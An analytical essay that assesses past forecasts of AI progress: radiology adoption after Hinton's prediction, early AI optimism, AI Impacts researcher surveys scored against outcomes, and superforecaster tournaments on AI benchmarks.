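AI arrived quickly for some individual diagnoses. CheXNet, a 2017 model, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. But most radiology models look for one condition in one type of image, and about 60% of them concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

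Many hospitals still don't use them. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that about 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% used it at all.

Demand for radiologists has grown. Their number in the United States rose by about 10% in the decade after Hinton's statement. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The average salary was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

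#### From the test set to the hospital

Models that do well on benchmarks often do worse in hospitals. Developers tend to train them on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, and accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital, where the equipment and patients differ.

An older technology shows that doctors' reactions to software also matter. In the 1990s, trials found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved such software in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of American mammograms. Yet early results in ordinary practice were poor. One study covered 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. The seven clinics that had adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the software's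 marks found barely half of the cancers, compared with 68% for specialists who read the same films without them. Many of those who saw the marks seem to have assumed that unmarked films were healthy.

This complicates a common argument for keeping both doctor and machine. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines software that detects 95% of lung nodules and a radiologist who detects 90%. If their errors were independent, together they would miss only one nodule in 200 (5% × 10%). But a radiologist who relaxes because the software is good will miss more. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz points out that detection software can also slow radiologists down, because they have to check its false alarms.

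#### Rules, insurance and the rest of the job

Software that works without a doctor faces a higher regulatory standard than software that assists one. Its makers must show, for example, that it will not interpret a blurred image. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

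These rules clearly prevent some substitution of AI for radiologists, but the mammography results suggest that part of the gap would remain without them. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's opinion article *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but argues that AI is not ready to do so on any meaningful scale.

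An AI that read images perfectly would still not do a radiologist's whole job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI halved their reading time, they would save 18% of their working day and could handle about 22% more cases (1/0.82). That would not have kept up with American radiologists' caseloads, which grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The 36% figure may be too low for the many radiologists who now read scans remotely and rarely see a patient, so AI could save more of their time.

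In 2025, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*, Hinton said that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Simon defended his chess forecast in a similar way. Even for the diagnostic task alone, Hinton's five-year forecast failed, and little in hospital practice suggests that AI met the ten-year one. Many people understood him to be predicting the disappearance of the profession, which is much further off.

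### Is the history of AI mainly one of failed optimism?

Muehlhauser examined this question by reading histories of the field and tracing well-known predictions to their original sources. He found overconfidence between about 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved it to 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

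But people have exaggerated some of the most famous examples. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In the same passage, though, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unstructured problem-solving, or dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, other researchers accused the reporter of inventing quotations, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

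Some people were also sceptical from the start. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field's methods in 1965 that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. The earliest known survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. A majority therefore expected it by 2022, which was too optimistic by most definitions, but only about a quarter gave forecasts close to the short timelines the period is known for.

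After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. One collection of published forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Researchers who remembered the earlier disappointment introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against exaggerating again.

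The record therefore contains one period of overoptimistic forecasts of human-level AI, followed by roughly two decades with very few forecasts to score, so it doesn't show that experts repeatedly predicted AGI and were wrong each time. Even the early record is probably skewed toward optimism, because most researchers published no date, and those who expected slow progress had less reason to publish one.

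### Measuring late cases against promoters and early ones against sceptics

Late milestones are usually measured against forecasts by enthusiasts such as Simon, Musk or Hinton, while early ones are usually measured against forecasts by sceptics or cautious specialists, such as David Levy or Rémi Coulom on Go. The table applies both kinds of forecast to the same milestone.

| Milestone | Enthusiast's forecast | Verdict | Cautious forecast | Verdict |
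|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion (1997) | Simon and Newell: by 1967 | 30 years late | Levy: no program will beat him by 1978 | Forecast correct |
| Public driverless rides (2020) | Brin: by 2017 | Three years late | Surveyed AI researchers: truck driving by 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI takes over diagnosis from scans | Hinton: by 2021, or 2026 at most | At least five years late | Gans and co-authors: people keep several roles in the medium term | Correct so far |
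| Go champion (2016) | Feng-Hsiung Hsu: by 2017 | Within the period | Levy: about 2035 | About 19 years early |
| Protein structure (2020) | No dated forecast known | None possible | Many in the field, as Venki Ramakrishnan recalled: decades later | Decades early, if he was right |

The chess row refers to a bet that Levy, then an International Master, made in 1968. He won it ten years later by beating the program CHESS 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The bet set only an earliest date, so Deep Blue can't be judged early or late against it. But it shows that a well-informed person at the time correctly expected slow progress. Levy's forecast for Go was about 19 years too late.

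The cautious forecast for driving comes from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents expected machines to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027. Driving a truck and driving a taxi are different problems, so the comparison is rough. Still, this forecast, unlike Brin's and Musk's, does not yet give a reason to call driverless vehicles late.

In their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors discussed Hinton's statement about radiology and concluded that people would still choose the images, interpret the machine's output and sometimes overrule it, at least in the short and medium term. At about the same time, Langlotz answered Hinton that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't. Neither forecast had a date, so both are hard to prove wrong, but they describe hospitals in 2026 better than Hinton's does.

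Promoters' incentives explain part of the pattern. A company that is raising money or recruiting engineers gains from announcing an early date, so the date it promises may be earlier than its honest median forecast. When such a promise fails, we learn more about corporate announcements than about whether informed forecasters expect AI too soon.

Yet careful specialists have also been too optimistic. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored eleven of his own predictions about AI for 2017. Seven came true, and the other four were advances he had wrongly thought more likely than not, such as a general solution to speech recognition. His Brier score was 0.22, little better than chance. His predictions were more accurate when he extended a measured trend than when he relied on a few optimistic experts. Researchers surveyed about when AI would fold laundry and play *Angry Birds*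 also gave dates that proved too early, and forecasters have overestimated how much AI would speed up programmers. A fairer test would check all the dates given by one group of forecasters, including those for milestones since forgotten.

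## Surveys that asked AI researchers to date specific milestones

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 when they expected AI to reach each milestone on a long list, and has repeated the survey three times since. Several people have checked the whole 2016 list against what AI went on to achieve.

### The 2016 list

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 of them, about a fifth, replied. Besides HLMI, the questions covered 32 narrower tasks in games, robotics, language, mathematics and music. Each respondent saw four of these tasks, chosen at random, so each task received about 44 answers. These were split between two wordings, one for dates (the date wording) and the other for the chances within 10, 20 and 50 years (the probability wording), so each median is based on only about 20 people.

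Many of the task descriptions were demanding. A program had to beat the best players of StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, at least half the time while seeing only a video of the screen. A robot had to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store. A two-legged robot had to outrun the fastest people over five kilometres of city streets. The hardest mathematical task was to come up with theorems publishable in top journals and prove them "routinely and autonomously".

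When the question asked for a date, the median answer for 28 of the 32 tasks fell within ten years, or by about mid-2026. The four exceptions were the two mathematical tasks, writing a bestseller, and translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel text.

### Levermore's score

In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked all 32 tasks for *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023). A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year, so he expected a task that was feasible 5.5 years after the survey to have a public result by 6.5 years. He scored only the date wording, because the first deadline under the probability wording was still three years away.

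He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The researchers' forecasts implied about 9. He got that number by using the dates they gave to estimate, for each task, the probability that it would be done within 5.5 years, and then adding up the probabilities.

For the Brier score, Levermore used a cruder method, rounding each probability down to the nearest one the researchers had given. For example, they gave a 10% chance of a program that writes simple Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10. A straight line between those points gives about 24% at 5.5 years, but Levermore counted it as 10%. Four tasks had not yet reached their 10% date, and he rounded those up to 10%. His revised verdicts give the following sums.

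| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, and dividing it by 32 gives the score of 0.21 in the revised version, Levermore (2023). Most of the total comes from six tasks that AI achieved even though Levermore had rounded their chances down to 10%. The rounding therefore makes the researchers' forecasts look somewhat worse than they were.

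He then recalculated the score with every forecast date moved later or sooner. Putting the dates 1.5 times as far away gave 0.26 (he also gives 0.27), and putting them 1.5 times closer gave 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24. The researchers had therefore judged the general pace about right, at least for the first six years.

They were less good at predicting which tasks AI would do first. AI had done four of the eight tasks to which they gave at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. Their score of 0.21 was still better than the average of about 0.27 from reassigning the forecasts to tasks at random. Levermore got 0.31 for random reassignment, but he did it only once. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that AI had actually done, would also have scored 0.21, though nobody knew that share in 2016.

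Small differences between these scores mean little, because some of the verdicts are subjective. If Levermore reverses his verdict on one task with a rounded probability of 10%, the score moves by 0.025. His original score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when he revised his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining a program's moves in a computer game. He also decided that AI could not yet write a history essay that would get high grades. A teacher gave one of ChatGPT's essays 5 out of 9, which is a good pass but not a high grade.

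Levermore could count only public results, not everything that was feasible, so he thought his total of 10 was probably too low.

### Alexander's count

Later in 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the same list by a simpler method in *Through a Glass Darkly*, comparing the median date for each task with the year in which AI first did it. He counted six tasks that came early and six that came late, and found that only one, beating the best human players of Angry Birds, had missed its 90% date. He was especially impressed that researchers in 2016 had picked 2023 as the year when AI would write good history essays, which he judged exactly right.

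His own tables do not quite support an even split, because the dates in them make at least seven tasks late. Five were overdue and still not done: telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The other two, sorting long lists and answering factual questions, were done a year late. Two of his six early tasks are also doubtful, and without them only four were early. His table for the 2016 survey lists reconstructing a scene from video as done in 2021 and transcribing speech as well as a person as done in 2022, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as not done.

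Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues made an earlier count in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They calculated that the 2016 respondents expected AI to complete 3.92 tasks by January 2022 (95% confidence interval 1 to 7), and found that it had completed two. One was poker, where Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals in 2019. The other was outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games, which the paper credits to DeepMind's Agent57 in 2020. Neither Levermore nor Alexander accepted the Atari result.

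By all three counts, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right or a little too optimistic about the pace of AI progress. The counts give no sign that AI was generally ahead of their forecasts by 2023, even though ChatGPT had surprised much of the public.

### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, of whom 45 had also answered in 2016. It asked the same questions, but the forecasts turned out much worse. Alexander found that nine tasks had arrived before their new median dates. No task could have been late yet, because the earliest of those dates was 2024. Eight of the nine arrived even before their 10% dates, which is more telling, because a well-calibrated group would expect only about three of the 32 tasks ever to arrive that early.

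AI had already reached three of the nine milestones when the researchers answered. It beat professionals at poker in 2019, and in 2021 it sorted images of unfamiliar objects into classes and wrote simple Python programs. The researchers' median forecast was 2027 for poker and 2025 for the other two.

These questions may have unfairly misled respondents. A researcher who sees a finished task on a list of future milestones may assume that the question means something harder, though some respondents did answer that the task was zero years away.

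This explanation can be checked against ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. Alexander's three judges ruled that it could do five tasks that AI had not done before. AI had not yet done these tasks when the researchers answered, so the questions about them were not tricks.

| Task that ChatGPT met | Median forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in its training data | 5 years away |
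| Answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 4 years away |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than such an expert | 5 years away |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 10 years away |
| Explain a program's moves in a computer game | 9 years away |

Misreading the questions therefore can't account for the whole failure. Some of the verdicts are generous, though. ChatGPT often made up facts in 2022, and a strict judge might not have ranked its answers above those of an expert who could search the web. Dating some of the five later would make the 2022 forecasts look better, but the forecasts would still be wrong about the tasks that AI had finished before the survey.

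#### Why the second group did so much worse

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. He compares this with Platt's law, a joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. If researchers always say that a fairly hard task is six years away, and it arrives in 2023, their forecast will look much better if they made it in 2016 than if they made it in 2022.

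The forecasts partly fit this idea. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the median dates for 27 of the 32 tasks moved later, typically by three years. Researchers put the five-kilometre race ten years away in both 2016 and 2022.

But some of those delays were sensible, because StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry had all missed their first forecast dates. Respondents also moved a few dates much earlier, which they would not have done if they were merely repeating a comfortable number. The median fell by 29 years for publishable theorems, 24 for the Putnam mathematics contest, and 14 for a bestselling novel.

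A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had found similar changes. Its 296 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 tasks, including the same three, even though the new questions required a public result. They put a 50% chance on the Atari task being achieved by 2024, but five or six months later DeepMind announced Agent57, which achieved it.

Researchers surveyed in 2022 also had trouble telling which tasks were close. Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to do the tasks and the order in which it did them. They expected Angry Birds first, but AI had still not achieved it when he wrote. The survey polled people who publish in AI rather than specialists in each task. Many of them specialised in one part of machine learning, and a person who builds vision systems may have no strong view about poker or pop songs.

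### Surveys after ChatGPT

The next survey took place in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to TIME, more than 2,700 researchers considered 39 tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a forecast of at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, download and fine-tune a language model by itself (train it further for a specific purpose), and write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician. Coding agents in 2026 can probably do the first two, which would make those two forecasts somewhat late.

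Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that the researchers also expected AI to be able to write a Top 40 song and a *New York Times* bestseller before 2030. The median forecast for the bestseller had fallen sharply, from 2046 in 2016 to 2032 in 2022 and then to before 2030. The forecast for the song had hardly changed, going from 2026 to 2029 and then to before 2030.

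In September 2026 AI Impacts published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents had answered in December 2024, so their forecasts were already more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and that about 10% replied. AI Impacts staff think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The results may therefore give the least weight to the people most likely to know about unreleased systems.

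### How much the wording matters

The two wordings also produced very different forecasts in 2016 for tasks other than the Putnam contest. Under the date wording, the median respondents gave six tasks a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years. Under the probability wording, the median chances for the same tasks and period were between 40% and 70%, including 55% for laundry and 40% for telephone banking.

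AI Impacts concluded that people consistently expect milestones to arrive later when they are asked for a probability. Levermore disagreed that the effect was consistent. He looked at ten tasks with a forecast at ten years and found that asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

The wording changes how many of the 32 tasks the researchers seem to have expected to be feasible by now. The first deadline under the probability wording passed in the middle of 2026, and adding up the median ten-year probabilities gives about 13 tasks. The date wording implies at least 18, if we count each task at the highest of the three stated probabilities whose predicted date had passed by then. If AI had done 15 of the tasks, the same group of researchers would have been too cautious under the probability wording and too optimistic under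 the date wording.

#### Averaging the answers

The dates also depend on how the answers are combined. For the Atari task, the plain median under the date wording was 2026. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the answers under both wordings, as Grace and colleagues had done, but combined them using medians instead of averages. This gave a date of late 2033. If Agent57 did complete the task in 2020, it was about six years early by the first date and more than thirteen years early by the second, though both dates come from the same people's forecasts. The poker milestone was on time by the plain median of 2019 and two years early by the fitted date of mid-2021.

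Neither method is obviously right. A plain median is easy to check, but it uses only half of the answers. Fitting curves lets an analyst use both halves, but it requires assuming a shape for beliefs that people expressed in three numbers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst must make judgements both in fitting a curve to each response and in combining the curves.

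#### Every task, or every occupation

The largest effect was on forecasts of AGI-like milestones. In 2016, researchers answered separate questions about when HLMI would arrive and when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. HLMI covers every task and therefore every occupation, so the occupation milestone cannot come later than HLMI, but their combined forecast was 2061 for HLMI and 2138 for occupations.

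The gap also appears in the raw answers, before any curves are fitted. When researchers were asked for dates, their median answers were 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for all occupations. When they were asked for the probability within 20 years, their median answers were 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for all occupations.

The order of the questions may be part of the reason. Before researchers gave a date for all occupations, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgery or one's own research probably brings more obstacles to mind than the phrase "every task". Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had never worked out a view and made one up when asked, so a small change in wording could change their answers a lot.

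The gap has narrowed but remains large. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations, a gap of 69 years, according to the peer-reviewed account by Korzekwa and co-authors. In the December 2024 survey, they were 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers still do not know why the gap is so wide. Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

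An analyst who quotes only the HLMI date is therefore choosing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. The gap between the two answers is much larger than most errors found in the narrower forecasts, so we can't use a good record on those tasks to decide which AGI date to believe.

### The 2016 list in October 2026

The table gives the plain medians under the date wording and the best available verdict on each task. "Early" and "late" are relative to the 2016 median. "Undone in 2023" means both Levermore and Alexander judged the task undone that year, though AI may well have done it since. Translation, reading aloud and imitating a singer are likely examples, because language and audio systems have improved so much.

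| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2027 | Done in 2019, on time |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020–21 | 2025 | Done in 2021, about on time |
| Write simple Python algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | Done in 2021, five years early |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2027 | Done in 2022, one year late |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | Done in 2022, one year late |
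| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | Done in 2022, four years early |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Done in 2022, four years early |
| Explain moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | Done in 2022, four years early; Levermore changed his verdict |
| Rebuild a scene from video | 2026 | 2027 | Disputed: Alexander lists it both as done in 2021 and as undone |
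| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | Disputed: Alexander lists it both as done in 2022 and as undone |
| Write a high-grade history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Disputed: Alexander has it done in 2023; Levermore had it undone that February |
| Beat game testers on all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | Disputed: done in 2020 according to Zhang and colleagues only |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2021 | 2025 | Disputed; late by the 2023 verdicts |
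| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | Done by 2025 on DeepSeek's figures, about 26 years early |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely | 2066 | 2037 | Unsettled; strong claims in 2026 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Undone in 2023, late |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | Undone in 2023, late |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Undone in 2023, late |
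| Provide telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | Undone in 2023, late |
| Translate like a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Undone in 2023 |
| Recognise an object from one labelled image | 2024 | 2027 | Undone in 2023 |
| Win at Go with a human amount of practice | 2024–25 | 2032 | Undone in 2023 |
| Win a five-kilometre race on two legs | 2026 | 2032 | Undone in 2023 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | Undone in 2023 |
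| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 2026 | 2028 | Undone in 2023 |
| Play a random computer game like a novice | 2026 | 2032 | Undone in 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | Undone in 2023 |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | Undone in 2023 |
| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 2026 | 2027 | Undone in 2023 |
| Work out the physics of a virtual world | 2026 | 2027 | Undone in 2023 |
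| Translate a newly discovered language | 2036 | 2032 | Undone in 2023 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 2046 | 2032 | Undone in 2023 |

Levermore and Alexander agree that AI has done eight of the tasks, and the Putnam result makes nine. Counting the first four disputed tasks brings the total to 13, the number that the probability wording implied for the middle of 2026. Any task that AI has completed since 2023 would raise the total further. The researchers who answered in probabilities therefore look about right or somewhat too cautious, and the true total may have reached the 18 or more that the date wording implied.

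#### Mathematics

The forecast for the Putnam contest is the clearest large error on the list. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human entrant scored 90. DeepSeek did not test the model under contest conditions, and the problems had been public for almost a year. Even if passing a stricter test took another year or two, the 2016 median would still be more than 20 years too late. The 2022 median of 2027 was much closer.

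Publishable theorems are harder to judge. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI released in October 2026. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, but OpenAI has warned that the others may contain errors. Besides producing correct proofs, a system that meets this milestone must routinely find theorems by itself that are important enough for a top journal. If mathematicians conclude that the model meets this standard, it will have done so 40 years before the 2016 median and 11 years before the 2022 one.

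#### Games and robots

Whether the StarCraft milestone came early depends on how strictly one reads the task. The survey required a program to win at least half its games against the best players, using only a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top league of the game's public ladder, in 2019, which would be two years early if it counted. But there are many Grandmasters, and neither Alexander nor Levermore, in his revised version, counted this as success.

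Angry Birds is the most embarrassing case for the researchers. In 2016 they gave a 90% chance of an AI champion within six years, and the groups surveyed in 2019 and 2022 both expected one before AI mastered any other task. No champion has appeared, perhaps partly because few well-funded laboratories have much to gain from building one. The forecasts were about what such a laboratory could do if it tried, so the lack of a champion is weaker evidence of a technical obstacle than it looks.

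Lack of interest is a less likely explanation for the delay in folding laundry, since a robot that did it well would be worth a lot of money. Alexander's table describes the standard as matching the best humans, but AI Impacts asked only for the quality and speed of a typical shop employee. Robots still hadn't met that lower standard in 2023, more than a year after the median date. The 2023 assessment of the five-kilometre race is probably out of date, because two-legged robots have become much faster. The 2016 median for the race was 2026, so a win this year would be on time by that forecast and six years early by the 2022 one.

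Levermore thought AI had advanced faster than the 2016 forecasts in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The Putnam result adds mathematics to the faster group. The researchers' roughly correct total in 2023 therefore came from errors in opposite directions that cancelled out for this set of tasks. Their forecasts would have looked too cautious if the list had included more language and mathematics tasks, or too optimistic with more robotics tasks.

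## Tournaments and panels that tested superforecasters on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked superforecasters about AI in two projects, a tournament in 2022 and a regular panel that began in 2025. Most of the AI benchmark results known so far are higher than the superforecasters expected. More recently, the institute has tested whether AI can forecast as well as they do.

### The 2022 tournament

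The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They forecast in four stages, with discussion along the way. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other participants more accurate.

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years well hold different views about the distant future. They asked 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

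The AI results surprised both groups. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* to show the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
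| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad gold standard in July 2025, before both groups' median dates and even their 10% dates. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Although the experts' probability was almost four times as high, their Brier score is only slightly better. The score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The experts score (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

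The results, including the superforecasters' average of 9.7%, are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because better language models raised the scores on all four tests. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to be wrong on every question. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but this calculation assumes that the outcomes were independent.

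#### Too much hope for climate technology

Superforecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress, as two forecasts from the same tournament show. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

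The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate on AI questions such as MMLU and less accurate on climate questions such as hydrogen. One possible explanation is that people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, which helps their forecasts only when progress is fast.

The type of progress may matter too. Cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture require companies to build and run large plants, while a laboratory can raise a benchmark score by training a better model. Driverless cars and radiology software also took much longer to spread than to do well in tests. But too few of the tournament's questions of each type have resolved to confirm that this difference matters.

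#### Accuracy across all the questions

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts who answered questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

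However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The median still did not beat the trend rule. It probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for that is weak.

The institute points out that both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even more than people expected. Extending a trend would have done better there, but the overall result does not show that it would have predicted the 2025 scores.

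The researchers also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the short-term questions and compared their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy and views on each long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was significant. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, when the institute can repeat the test with forecasts made about eight years ahead.

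### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The organisers looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

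Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, but events have already tested a few of its forecasts.

#### Hard programming problems

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Shortly after the survey, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025, almost five years earlier than the median expert expected. Later sets of problems may be harder, but the institute says the official answer to its question can no longer be lower than 33%.

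A commenter under the institute's post pointed out that this score comes from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The median forecast of 14% was equivalent to solving about two.

A model that solves 14% of problems like these in the long run would still solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best score among many models, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but we cannot tell by how much from five solved problems.

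#### Longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

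The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so some panelists may have known the figure when they answered.

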